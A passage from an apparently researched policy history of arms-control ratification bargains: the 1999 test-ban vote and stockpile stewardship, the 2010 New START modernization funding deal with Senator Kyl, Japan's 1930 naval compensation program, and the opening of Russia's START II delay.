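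But Hecker also had technical reasons to prefer stewardship to a limited testing program. He feared that a laboratory allowed only a few tests a year would become the "Jiffy Lube of the nuclear weapons business", carrying out routine maintenance without the scientists to solve a serious problem. He made the same argument in 1997 in reply to questions from Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who opposed the treaty (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-267*).

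Reis saw the treaty as a chance to get money for the laboratories. According to Hecker, Reis thought politicians who wanted both a test ban and reliable weapons would have to pay for them. Reis took the laboratory directors to Congress and the White House budget office to make the case, and Hecker thinks the treaty helped. The money and the safeguards probably kept the laboratories from opposing the ban, but Hecker still says of it, "I accept it, but I do not promote it."

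France did more or less what Drell had recommended to O'Leary, carrying out six final tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing the treaty. President Jacques Chirac said that France needed the data to maintain its weapons by simulation afterward. China was also still testing, and the two countries' plans strained the treaty talks, according to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026). France then closed its Pacific test site and built a simulation program much like the American one, with supercomputers, X-ray machines and a giant laser near Bordeaux. Its weapons scientists got both a last round of tests and new facilities, while the Americans got only the facilities. France ratified the treaty in 1998, but Chirac did not need a two-thirds vote in parliament.

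### The Senate accepts the safeguards and rejects the treaty

Jesse Helms, still the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held up the treaty for two years. He would not release it until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms wanted to defeat, including the Kyoto climate treaty. In the spring of 1999, Kyl began quietly collecting promises from Republicans to vote against the test ban. Democrats did not know this and kept demanding a vote, and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to stay on the Senate floor.

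In late September Trent Lott, the Republican leader, suddenly offered a vote within days, with only hours of debate. The Democrats had demanded a vote so publicly that they could hardly refuse. According to *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008), the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, hoped the treaty's popularity would win over moderate Republicans.

The Chiefs, now led by General Shelton, backed the treaty with its safeguards. Helms said he had no problem with the safeguards themselves, and the Senate added them to the resolution without objection. On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty 48 to 51, with one senator voting "present" and only four Republicans in favor.

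The safeguards dealt with only some of the opponents' objections. Kyl and his allies expected the United States to obey the treaty while other countries cheated. Research on monitoring might reduce that risk, but nobody could guarantee that monitoring would detect every very small test. Opponents also doubted that a ban would stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and money for American laboratories could not address that objection.

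Some also thought stewardship was a poor substitute for testing. James Schlesinger, an influential opponent of the treaty and a former secretary of both defense and energy, argued that the program would not be ready until about 2010 and that confidence in the weapons would keep falling until then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Six former defense secretaries backed the treaty's rejection.

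The laboratory directors might have rebutted Schlesinger, but their testimony hurt the treaty more than it helped. Hecker had stepped down as director of Los Alamos by then. He recalls that Paul Robinson, the new director of Sandia, essentially told the senators that the treaty was a bad idea, and that the other two directors failed to distance themselves from him. Hecker thought his successor had given careful testimony, similar to what he would have given. But the hearing left the impression that all three directors opposed the treaty. The laboratories had agreed to live without testing, and Clinton needed them to persuade doubtful senators that this was wise.

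Senators also had little to gain by voting yes. Congress had been paying for stewardship for several years and could continue without the treaty. A senator who cared about the laboratories could vote no and still keep the new facilities, the moratorium and the option of resuming tests later. Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, where Los Alamos and Sandia are based, voted against the treaty.

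Clinton had done better in 1997 with the Chemical Weapons Convention. He faced the same Republican leaders, but that time he made concessions to Lott and reached a separate compromise with Helms. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26. The deals were only part of the reason. Clinton had also campaigned hard, the chemical industry had lobbied for the treaty, and Richard Lugar, a respected Republican, had won over undecided colleagues.

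The test ban had none of these advantages. Bower blames a weak White House campaign and the hostility left by Clinton's impeachment, and thinks negotiation could probably have resolved the technical objections if they had been the only obstacle. Hecker knew Kyl well and thought his opposition was sincere. If so, a bigger package would probably not have won Kyl's vote, though it might have won over some of the Republicans he recruited. Nobody really tested this, because the schedule left almost no time for bargaining.

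### Results and complaints

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since September 1992. By 2009 the secretaries of defense and energy had sent the president 13 annual assessments saying that the weapons were safe and reliable without testing. Von Hippel reported in 2019 that this was still the case. The stewardship program began after the moratorium, so it did not cause the United States to stop testing, but it probably made the moratorium easier to maintain, because the laboratories never had to tell a president that only a test could settle a serious doubt.

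Some disarmament advocates opposed the bargain from the start. Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995), in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, argued that the experiments threatened American compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* points out that under a test ban countries may still refurbish their weapons, improve them and develop new ones.

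As of 2019, however, the United States had not added a new warhead design to its stockpile. The laboratories wanted to design "Reliable Replacement Warheads" with larger margins for error, and pursued the idea until 2008. By then, most weapons experts had concluded that the existing designs could last without testing. The critics have a stronger case about money. By 2019 the weapons budget, adjusted for inflation, was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 percent since the Cold War ended. Von Hippel attributes part of the growth to poor management in the Energy Department, and perhaps to the for-profit companies that helped run the laboratories.

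The treaty's opponents complained that the government had spent too little on the safeguards. In 2009 a congressional commission agreed that recent funding had been "inadequate". Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned of a "brain drain" among weapons designers. One of the main types of seismometer in a network that helps detect foreign tests had been out of production for ten years.

Critics called the $68.9 billion program underfunded, and some of their specific complaints were plausible. The laboratories had built impressive facilities but were short of staff, and some critics suggested moving a little of the construction money into hiring. The laboratory directors also had an obvious interest in asking for more. According to the Congressional Research Service, a more basic problem was that the safeguards did not specify how the government should carry them out. The two sides therefore had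 no agreed way to judge whether it had kept its promise. Some opponents were also complaining about old production plants, which Clinton's safeguards did not mention. The Obama administration later put a lot of money into those plants to win votes for New START.

The ability to resume testing seems to have declined most. Barry Hannah, who had managed a Navy warhead program, warned that people were forgetting how to conduct a test and suggested practicing every year with a dummy device. The tower for Icecap, a joint test with Britain that the moratorium stopped in 1993, still stands in Nevada with its instruments hanging inside and is now a tourist attraction.

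### The threat to resume testing

In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, since the Energy Department conducts nuclear tests, and some people thought he was talking about missiles, as Lewis and Stein (2025) discuss in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge.

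Stewardship offers little protection against a decision like this. The program can address doubts about whether American warheads work, but Trump said his reason for testing was what other countries were doing.

In early 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020. China and Russia deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic evidence inconclusive. An inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including the United States and China.

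The United States has continued the monitoring research that Clinton promised. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) says the experiment will help detect "decoupled" tests, in which a country hides a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber that muffles the shock. The agency believes China carried out a test of this kind.

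A week later, the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). As of October 2026, Trump had not carried out his threat to resume nuclear explosive testing.

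## New START in 2010: $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex

Military leaders backed New START throughout, so President Obama did not have to win them over with new weapons as Nixon and Carter had. The demands came from senators instead. Their main negotiator was Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who had lined up votes against the test ban in 1999 and was now his party's second-ranking senator. Kyl pressed the administration into planning to spend $85 billion over ten years on the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, but then voted against the treaty.

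### Why the military did not need persuading

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and brought back the on-site inspections that had stopped when START I expired in December 2009. One article allowed "modernization and replacement of strategic offensive arms", so both countries could build new missiles, submarines and bombers as long as their totals stayed within the limits.

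The armed services gave up little under the treaty. The United States planned to keep all 14 of its missile submarines, up to 420 land-based missiles in its 450 silos, and up to 60 of its 94 nuclear bombers, according to *The New START Treaty*, a fact sheet the administration issued in May 2010. The secretary of defense had chosen this force after hearing the Joint Chiefs' recommendations. The commander of the nuclear forces testified that 1,550 warheads were enough for every mission, and seven of his predecessors agreed.

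The Pentagon did want money for nuclear weapons. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had said there was "absolutely no way" to keep a credible deterrent with fewer weapons unless the country either resumed testing or modernized. In June 2010 he told senators that he had spent four springs asking Congress for this money and finally had "a fair shot" at getting it. But he already supported the treaty by then, and the threat to withhold votes came from the senators.

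### What was in the section 1251 report

President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty had passed unanimously without a bargain of this kind, but Republicans told Obama what they wanted before he had a treaty to submit. In December 2009, 41 senators, seven more than it takes to defeat a treaty, wrote to him that modernization had to begin "in earnest" in his 2011 budget if he was considering further cuts to the arsenal. Congress had also required the president, in section 1251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2010, to report on how he would maintain the country's warheads, the plants and laboratories that support them, and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them.

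In February 2010, as a first installment, Obama asked for $7 billion for the NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2011, almost 10 percent more than the year before. In May he sent the Senate the treaty together with the section 1251 report, which proposed $80 billion over ten years for the NNSA and well over $100 billion for delivery systems.

The NNSA money would pay for refurbishing warheads, the stewardship research that had replaced nuclear testing, and two very large buildings: a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Some of the buildings they would replace dated from the Second World War. When Kyl asked a manager at Oak Ridge what worried him most, the man said it was keeping the place going for another 10 or 12 years.

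In November the administration added $4.1 billion to the plan for 2012 through 2016, which brought the ten-year total to just over $85 billion. The White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010) called this level of funding "unprecedented since the end of the Cold War".

### How much of the money was new

Most of the $85 billion would have gone to the NNSA anyway. The size of the increase depends on the starting point:

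| NNSA weapons budget, fiscal 2011–2020 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|
| The 2010 budget of $6.4 billion, repeated each year | $64 billion |
| The 2011 request of $7 billion, repeated each year | $70 billion |
| The plan of May 2010 | $80 billion |
| The plan of November 2010 | $85–86 billion |

*Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (Collina, 2010) put the increase at $15 billion, or 21 percent, above a baseline of $70 billion. John Kerry, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, used the same baseline in the Senate debate. That baseline matches ten years of funding at the 2011 level, so it already includes the raise Obama requested in February. Compared with the 2010 budget, the plan added about $21 billion. These figures don't account for inflation. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the NNSA would have needed about $71 billion to keep the buying power it had in 2010, which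 leaves roughly $14 billion of real growth.

Only about $5 billion of the $85 billion, spread over the decade, came out of the talks with Kyl, and some of that covered costs the government would have had to pay anyway. About a quarter of the $4.1 billion went to pensions for the contractors' employees. The *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010*, the revised section 1251 report, also explained that the May estimates for the two buildings were based on designs only about 10 percent complete. By November the designs were 45 percent complete, and the estimates had risen to $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion for the plutonium facility and $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion for the uranium plant.

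Neither side wanted to call the increase a payment. The administration presented it as a better estimate of costs. Kyl told the Senate that it was "not a matter of some kind of negotiation", and later recalled officials admitting that they had underfunded the program. Both accounts are plausible, because the early estimates were too low. But the administration revised them months ahead of the usual budget schedule for a senator whose support it needed.

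The $100 billion for delivery systems contained even less that was new. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, told a senator that most of the money would maintain and upgrade existing bombers, missiles and submarines, in an answer quoted in *New START and Nuclear Modernization* (Reif 2010). The one big new project was a replacement for the Ohio-class submarine, at about $29 billion through 2020. Chilton said the estimate did not include money for a new land-based missile, bomber or air-launched cruise missile because the Pentagon was still studying its options for all three.

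### Kyl's terms and his refusal

In early August 2010 Kyl told reporters that satisfying him might take as much as $10 billion on top of the money already promised. He denied that he was setting a price for his support, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START*. He also wanted Congress to appropriate the first of the money, and the administration to show him its next budget, before the Senate voted, because he worried that the program would "go for a while and peter out". Laird and the Joint Chiefs had lost their leverage in 1972 once the Senate approved the ABM Treaty, and Kyl was trying to get as much as he could before the vote on New START.

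The administration tried hard to satisfy him. When Congress passed a stopgap law in September that held most agencies to the previous year's spending, the White House persuaded it to make an exception for the NNSA's increase. Officials also finished the NNSA's 2012 figures about three months before a president normally releases a budget.

The midterm elections on November 2 gave Obama a reason to seek a vote on the treaty before the new Senate met in January, when the number of Republican votes he needed would rise from nine to 14. On November 12 General Chilton and two senior officials flew to Arizona and spent three hours going over the new figures with Kyl and his staff. Gary Samore, Obama's adviser on arms control, said afterward that the two sides had "reached basic agreement" on the money.

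Four days later Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could take up the treaty before January. He cited the Senate's other work and the "complex and unresolved issues related to START and modernization". The announcement surprised White House officials, who had talked to him or his staff at least 30 times since August 2009. They published the $85 billion plan the next day anyway.

Kyl may have concluded that he had nothing more to gain. *The New York Times* quoted him as saying about money from the administration that "we've probably got all we're going to get out of them". He had also opposed arms-control treaties for years, and a lack of funding may never have been his main objection. Richard Lugar, the only Republican senator then openly calling for a vote that year, said that senators who prefer not to vote "attempt to find reasons not to vote".

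Obama could have withdrawn the offer, and Gates and Lugar both warned that the modernization plan might not survive if the treaty failed. But the plan was Obama's best argument for persuading other Republicans, and he kept it in place.

### Two senators from Tennessee

Kreps and colleagues write that Obama scrambled to find other endorsers after Kyl refused, and that the most important one in the Senate was Bob Corker. Corker, a Tennessee Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had worked closely with Kyl on the budget. On November 24 the two men told their Republican colleagues that the new plan met some but not all of their concerns. They wanted the government to commit money to the two buildings several years in advance.

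The other senator from Tennessee, Lamar Alexander, sat on the Appropriations Committee, which writes the annual spending bills. He admired Kyl's persistence and pointed out that none of the weapons plants was in Arizona, so Kyl was not seeking money for his own state. Oak Ridge, however, is in Tennessee, so Alexander and Corker had a local reason to want the plan as well as a national one, though neither man's statements show how much the local reason mattered.

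On December 16 Alexander and three other appropriators, two of them Democrats, wrote to Obama that they would support both the treaty and full funding for modernization. They asked him to put "the funding identified in that report" into his future budgets. If he ever limited spending outside defense, they wanted him to treat the NNSA's weapons money as defense spending and exempt it. Like Obama, the four senators could not bind Congress, but they expected to be in charge of the relevant bills.

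Obama replied on December 20. He described the $85 billion plan and wrote that his administration would "pursue these programs and capabilities for as long as I am President". He also agreed to consider the NNSA's weapons money "on the same basis as defense spending". Alexander told the Senate the next day that the president had said he would request the funds. The letter was a little less definite, because Obama committed to programs and capabilities but gave the dollar figures only as a projection. The Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) prints both letters in full.

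Alexander said he would vote for the treaty partly because of the $85 billion. He argued that cutting warheads without making sure the rest worked would leave the country with "a collection of wet matches".

Obama also made a concession on missile defense. Many Republicans feared the treaty would restrict it, especially as Russia had declared that it might withdraw from the treaty if American defenses grew too strong. On December 18 Obama wrote to the Senate's leaders that the treaty placed no limits on missile-defense programs. He promised to deploy all four phases of a planned system in Europe, as long as he was president and Congress funded it.

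### The conditions and the vote

Kyl opposed the treaty but wrote one of the last changes to the resolution of ratification. His amendment originally required Obama to certify that he intended to speed up the design of the two buildings and to request "advanced funding" covering several years of work on them. Kerry objected that the government could not hurry such complicated plants by spending more, and that a treaty resolution was the wrong place to try. Byron Dorgan, the North Dakota Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that funded the weapons program, thought it made no sense to spend large sums on buildings that engineers had not finished designing.

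Kyl and Kerry settled on softer language. Obama would accelerate the design "to the extent possible" and, once engineers completed it, request full funding, "on a multi-year basis as appropriate". The Senate accepted the amendment without a recorded vote.

The final text, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), contained 14 conditions that were "binding upon the President". Four of them concerned compensation:

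- Condition 9 declared that the United States was committed to spending at least as much as the ten-year plan. If Congress provided less, the president had to report within 60 days on how he would make up the shortfall and whether the treaty was still in the national interest.
- Condition 11 required the president to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, along with the air-launched cruise missile.
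- Condition 13 was Kyl's amendment on the two buildings.
- Condition 14 required the president to certify that the United States would continue to develop and deploy missile defenses, and to tell Russia so.

The conditions required the president to write reports and state his intentions, but they didn't require anyone to spend a particular sum, because condition 9 expressed the funding commitment only as the Senate's opinion. A president could sincerely certify that he intended to build the plutonium facility and later change his mind.

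The Senate approved the treaty on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted yes, including Corker, Alexander and the other Republican who had signed the appropriators' letter. Kyl voted no, and so did John McCain, who had helped write the missile-defense condition.

Corker said during the debate that the administration had tried to solve problems even for "people who they know will not vote for the treaty". Those efforts may still have been useful, because Republicans had more or less deputized Kyl to negotiate for them, and meeting his demands gave the others a standard they could point to. Corker told undecided colleagues that the result might as well be called the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010" (Congressional Record, 2010).

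### The charge of bad faith

Funding began to fall short of the plan within a year. In February 2011 Obama requested the full $7.6 billion the plan called for in fiscal 2012, but Congress cut the request by $416 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Panetta and Chu* (2012) blames the first cut on House Republicans, who had controlled the chamber since January.

In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which settled a fight over the national debt by limiting spending for a decade. The appropriators had asked Obama to protect the NNSA by treating its weapons money like defense spending. This now offered little protection because the new law also limited defense spending.

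In his next budget, in February 2012, Obama asked for $372 million less than the plan had set for fiscal 2013. The budget also delayed work on two types of warhead by two years and the Los Alamos plutonium facility by at least five. Kyl told the Senate that the budget broke a written commitment, according to the Congressional Record (2012). He put the shortfall at $4.3 billion over five years, slightly more than the $4.1 billion the administration had added in November 2010.

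Kyl suggested that Obama was using the deficit as an excuse to do what he had always wanted. Kyl also quoted Gates, by then retired, as saying that the modernization program had played "a fairly significant role" in the Senate's willingness to approve the treaty. Alexander doubted the treaty would have passed without the promise, according to Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops* (2012).

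The administration blamed the shortfall on tighter budgets and on cuts that Congress itself had made. The page-and-a-half report required by condition 9 arrived in June 2012, almost four months late. It contained no request for more money, stated that the shortfall had not harmed the safety or reliability of American weapons, and concluded that the treaty was still in the national interest. In a covering letter, the secretaries of defense and energy wrote that the administration "continues to pursue these programs and capabilities", which was almost exactly what Obama had promised in 2010.

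By that standard the administration had a reasonable defense. The 2013 request was still 5 percent higher than what Congress had provided for 2012, while other agencies faced cuts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the country's ability to maintain its weapons mattered more than spending targets from two years earlier. General Kehler, Chilton's successor, backed the plan but was uneasy about what would happen after 2013, according to *STRATCOM Chief Backs Modernization*.

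The delay at Los Alamos is harder to defend. Obama had certified that he intended to speed up the design of the plutonium facility, and a year later he postponed it by at least five years. His promise to request full funding applied only after engineers completed the design, so he may not have broken it. But senators who voted for the treaty because of the new buildings did not get what they had reason to expect.

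Kyl's allies had few ways to enforce the bargain once the treaty took effect. The House passed a defense bill that would have delayed, or perhaps blocked, the treaty's reductions unless spending matched the plan. But holding up the treaty would also have hurt the United States, which wanted the inspections and the limits on Russia.

### What the plan became

Plans for delivery systems, unlike those for the plutonium facility, have grown. In 2010 the Pentagon had settled on only one major new weapon, the submarine. The Pentagon is now replacing all three parts of its nuclear force, as well as its air-launched cruise missile.

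| Weapon | Plan in November 2010 | Program today |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine | $29.4 billion through 2020, first boat in service in 2029 | Columbia class |
| Land-based missile | A study of the options by 2014, no cost estimate | Sentinel |
| Bomber | $1.7 billion through 2015, type of aircraft undecided | B-21 Raider |
| Air-launched cruise missile | About $800 million for development, production from about 2025 | Long Range Standoff missile |

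The NNSA is also refurbishing or replacing the warheads. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernizing American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 through 2034, about five times the roughly $185 billion in the November 2010 plan. The comparison exaggerates the growth because prices have risen since 2010 and the later figure also covers command and communications systems and an allowance for overruns.

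Even so, the 2010 plan left out most of the cost of the new weapons. Senators spent months arguing over $4.1 billion for the NNSA, but they probably won a more valuable concession in condition 11, which stated that the president intended to modernize or replace the whole force. Nobody had estimated the total cost of doing so, and the Pentagon could not yet say what a new land-based missile would cost.

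### The treaty ends and the spending continues

New START took effect on February 5, 2011. Both countries completed the required reductions by the February 2018 deadline, and in February 2021 they agreed to extend the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argued that events had proved the treaty's critics right. The critics had good reason to distrust Russia, but the treaty had already produced the reductions it called for.

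The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. A year earlier, Sen. Edward J. Markey's office had warned in *One Year from Expiration of New START Nuclear Treaty* (2025) that without a new agreement there would be no legal limits on either country's long-range nuclear forces.

The modernization program continued, and its schedule had never depended on how long the treaty lasted. The 2010 plan had the first new submarine entering service in 2029, which turned out to be three years after the treaty ended. The Pentagon was replacing weapons that were wearing out, and it expected the new ones to last for decades. Senators who accepted modernization in exchange for New START got only 15 years of legal limits, and Russia's participation was suspended for the last three.

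### Did the treaty cause the program or protect it?

Kyl and Corker disagreed about this on the day of the vote, in speeches printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010). Kyl said that modernization was "independent of the ratification of the treaty" and quoted Thomas D'Agostino, the head of the NNSA, who considered the investment essential whether or not the Senate approved New START. Corker agreed that the two were separate subjects but had "no question" that the commitments would not exist without the treaty.

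Kyl's view fits the delivery systems fairly well. The oldest Ohio-class submarines would begin to retire in 2027, and the Air Force expected to keep its existing land-based missiles and cruise missiles only until about 2030. Any president would have had to decide whether to replace them. The Navy had begun paying for research on the new submarine in fiscal 2010, before Obama signed the treaty.

Corker has the better case on the NNSA's budget. Officials had been calling for new plants for years, yet the agency lost about 20 percent of its buying power between 2005 and 2010. Gates had repeatedly asked for more money without success. It came only when a president needed Republican votes, and Kreps and colleagues report that Obama called the $80 billion more than he would have preferred to commit. But NNSA funding soon fell short of the plan, so the treaty may have had less effect on it than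 the $85 billion figure suggests.

The treaty also changed who supported the spending. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, wrote in 2010 that New START let some Democrats who were usually wary of nuclear weapons vote for modernization and some Republicans who distrusted arms control vote for the treaty. They thought that rejecting the treaty might break this consensus and result in no modernization. Gates and Lugar gave similar warnings. All four were arguing for ratification, so they had reason to overstate the danger.

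The deal most likely got the NNSA its money sooner and made it harder for Democrats to oppose new missiles and bombers in later years. It explains the program's present size less well, because Obama had promised to pursue modernization only while he was president, and after he left office in January 2017, later presidents and Congresses chose to keep funding it.

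## Japan in 1930 and Russia in 2000: similar bargains outside the United States

Kyl's leverage came from the Senate's two-thirds rule, but governments without such a rule have also made compensation deals, so the rule is not their only cause. In 1930 the Japanese cabinet promised its navy new spending to get a naval treaty ratified, although the treaty did not need parliament's approval. In 2000 the Russian parliament, which could approve START II by a simple majority, attached demands for nuclear spending to its consent. The Japanese promise was a real bargain with the navy, while the Russian demands came mostly from legislators.

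### What the London treaty took from the Japanese navy

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan six tons of battleships for every ten that the United States or Britain could have, but it did not limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. In January 1930 the naval powers met in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted an agreement because he was trying to cut spending and stay on good terms with the United States and Britain.

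The navy had three demands, which the cabinet adopted before the conference, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan got only the first, and not quite all of that:

| Type of ship | Japan's demand | London Naval Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| All cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 70% of the American total | Just under 70% |
| Heavy cruisers, with eight-inch guns | 70% of the American total | 60%, though the United States agreed to delay three ships, which kept Japan above 70% until 1936 |
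| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, the same as the United States |

The Naval General Staff, which planned for war, cared most about heavy cruisers and submarines. It expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific and wanted to wear that fleet down before a decisive battle closer to Japan. Its chief, Admiral Katō Kanji, told Hamaguchi that with so few submarines the navy would struggle to capture the Philippines or patrol as far as Hawaii.

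The navy was divided over the treaty. According to *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993), opposition to arms limits had grown throughout the 1920s, particularly on the General Staff, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry favored limits. The ministry ran the navy's budget and administration, and its officials knew that Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States.

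### Who could decide the size of the navy

Under Japan's constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and the chief of the Naval General Staff could advise him without going through the cabinet. But the cabinet drew up the budget, and the constitution did not make clear whether the chief of staff or the cabinet should decide how many ships the navy needed. Some officials in the Navy Ministry considered this a political decision because it depended on money. Katō's supporters thought the government could not accept a limit that the chief of staff opposed.

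Hamaguchi went ahead anyway. He was acting navy minister as well as prime minister, because the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, was in London as a delegate. When the cabinet met to accept the compromise, the vice navy minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, stated the navy's objections but had no vote. The delegates signed the treaty on April 22.

Katō seems to have accepted the compromise at one point, but then tried to get the emperor to block it. The General Staff, the main opposition party and right-wing groups accused the government of usurping the emperor's right of supreme command. The dispute over cruisers had become one about whether civilians could overrule the navy on defense.

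### The navy's conditions

The cabinet first promised to make up for the treaty's "defects" when it sent its final instructions to London. It still had to get the treaty past two groups that advised the emperor: the Supreme Military Council, made up of senior officers, and the mostly civilian Privy Council.

In June the government replaced Katō as chief of staff with Taniguchi Naozane, who supported the treaty. Katō kept his seat on the Supreme Military Council, but Taniguchi joined it too and canceled out his vote. On July 23 the naval councillors accepted the treaty on condition that the government make up the shortfall by means the treaty allowed. They also told the emperor that the navy opposed extending the treaty when it expired in 1936.

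The Japanese cabinet agreed to compensate the navy, "economic and other circumstances permitting", according to *Katō's final years*, a chapter on Admiral Katō's career. That condition gave the cabinet a way out of its promise, and the US Senate's 1990 safeguards contained a similar one.

Katō's side also wanted Takarabe to resign as navy minister, a concession that cost no money. He did so on October 3, the day after Japan ratified the treaty. The Otago Daily Times' *Ratification by Japan* (1930) took this as confirmation that Katō's supporters had dropped their opposition only on condition that Takarabe resign.

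It is hard to say how much the promise of ships and aircraft contributed to ratification. Hamaguchi also had the support of the public and of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the emperor. The emperor had told Hamaguchi to try to conclude a treaty quickly. But the government repeated its promise after the councillors reported, so it evidently thought it could not ignore the navy even after Katō had lost his post.

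The cabinet and the navy had not agreed on a sum when the treaty was ratified. The navy wanted 500 million yen, about $250 million at the time. The government tried to cut this by around 125 million yen, but the navy would not go below 378 million. In early October the New Zealand Herald's *Japanese Budget* (1930) reported that the navy had raised its estimates to pay for a large expansion of its air force, while the Finance Ministry was determined to reduce them.

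The government had chosen Taniguchi because he favored the treaty, but even he insisted that the government keep its promise. On October 22 the new vice minister, Kobayashi Seizō, complained that with the proposed allocation the navy could "move neither hand nor foot". The two sides eventually compromised, but by then their quarrel was public.

### The 1931 program

The cabinet approved the supplementary program in November 1930, and parliament did so in 1931. It provided about 247 million yen over six years for 39 ships and 45 million yen over three years for 14 naval air groups. The ships were four light cruisers, 12 destroyers, four torpedo boats, nine submarines, four minelayers and six minesweepers. In 1932 the government added a submarine tender and two submarine chasers.

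The two sums total 292 million yen, well below the navy's minimum of 378 million. The navy's figure may have included other costs, such as improvements to existing ships, so the gap does not prove that the government fell that far short of the navy's demand.

Some of the shipbuilding would probably have happened without a bargain, since the treaty allowed Japan to replace old ships. The treaty freed some money by stopping work on replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936, according to its text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

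The navy tried to get as much fighting power as possible out of the ships it was allowed. The new *Mogami*-class cruisers counted as light cruisers because of their 6.1-inch guns, but after the treaty expired the navy gave them eight-inch guns, which made them the heavy cruisers Katō had wanted. The torpedo boats were small enough to fall outside the tonnage limits, but their designers put too many weapons on them, and one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

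Aviation offered more room, because the naval treaties limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft that flew from land. Along with the new air groups, the navy worked on large seaplanes, land-based bombers and carrier attack planes, and trained crews in dive bombing and torpedo attacks. Long-range bombers could help weaken an American fleet before the main battle, a job the General Staff had planned for submarines and heavy cruisers. The Mitsubishi G3M, a land-based bomber that entered service in the mid-1930s, helped sink two large British warships off Malaya in December 1941.

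The air groups received only about 15 percent of the program's money, though their share was about a quarter in the first three years if the navy spent each sum evenly over time. The treaty seems to have moved some effort into aviation, but most of the money still went to ships. The American and British navies were also expanding their air arms, and Japan would surely have done the same without the treaty. The limits on ships gave Japan another reason to expand its air arm, especially with bombers that did not need a carrier.

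Spending grew much faster later in the decade, but the promise of 1930 had less to do with that growth. In June 1933 Japan adopted another naval program, worth 440 million yen over three years. *Japanese Programme*, a press report, called the program a response to American shipbuilding and described American aircraft carriers as "a special menace". Total naval spending rose from 404 million yen in 1933 to 530 million in 1935.

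### Why the money did not satisfy the treaty's opponents

Katō wanted more submarines and cruisers, but he also saw the ratio as a matter of national prestige. He believed Japan had a sovereign right to a navy as large as the American one, so he considered even 70 percent a concession. New air groups might make up for missing submarines, but Japan would still have formally accepted a smaller navy. He also resented the way Hamaguchi had overruled the General Staff, and more spending could not undo that.

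The bargain secured the councillors' acquiescence for only a few years. They had already declared that the treaty should end in 1936, and officers who opposed it could accept the new ships while preparing to end the limits.

The bargain also did little to protect the people who had made it. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* places Takarabe, Yamanashi and two other senior admirals, Saitō Makoto and Okada Keisuke, on the treaty's side. It places Katō, his deputy Suetsugu Nobumasa and Tōgō Heihachirō, Japan's most famous admiral, against it. In November 1930 a gunman fatally wounded Hamaguchi. Ōsumi Mineo became navy minister in 1933 and forced Yamanashi and several other supporters of arms limits out of the navy. Japan renounced the Washington treaty and in 1936 walked out of the second London conference.

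Hamaguchi had compensated the navy as an institution, but he had not weakened the faction that opposed the treaty. Once that faction took control, nobody left in the navy had a reason to defend the bargain.

### The Duma's long delay over START II

START II, signed in January 1993, limited the United States and Russia to 3,500 long-range warheads each and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Such missiles were the core of the Russian force, whereas the United States kept most of its warheads on submarines. President Boris Yeltsin submitted the treaty to parliament in 1995, and the Duma, the lower house, took five years to approve it.

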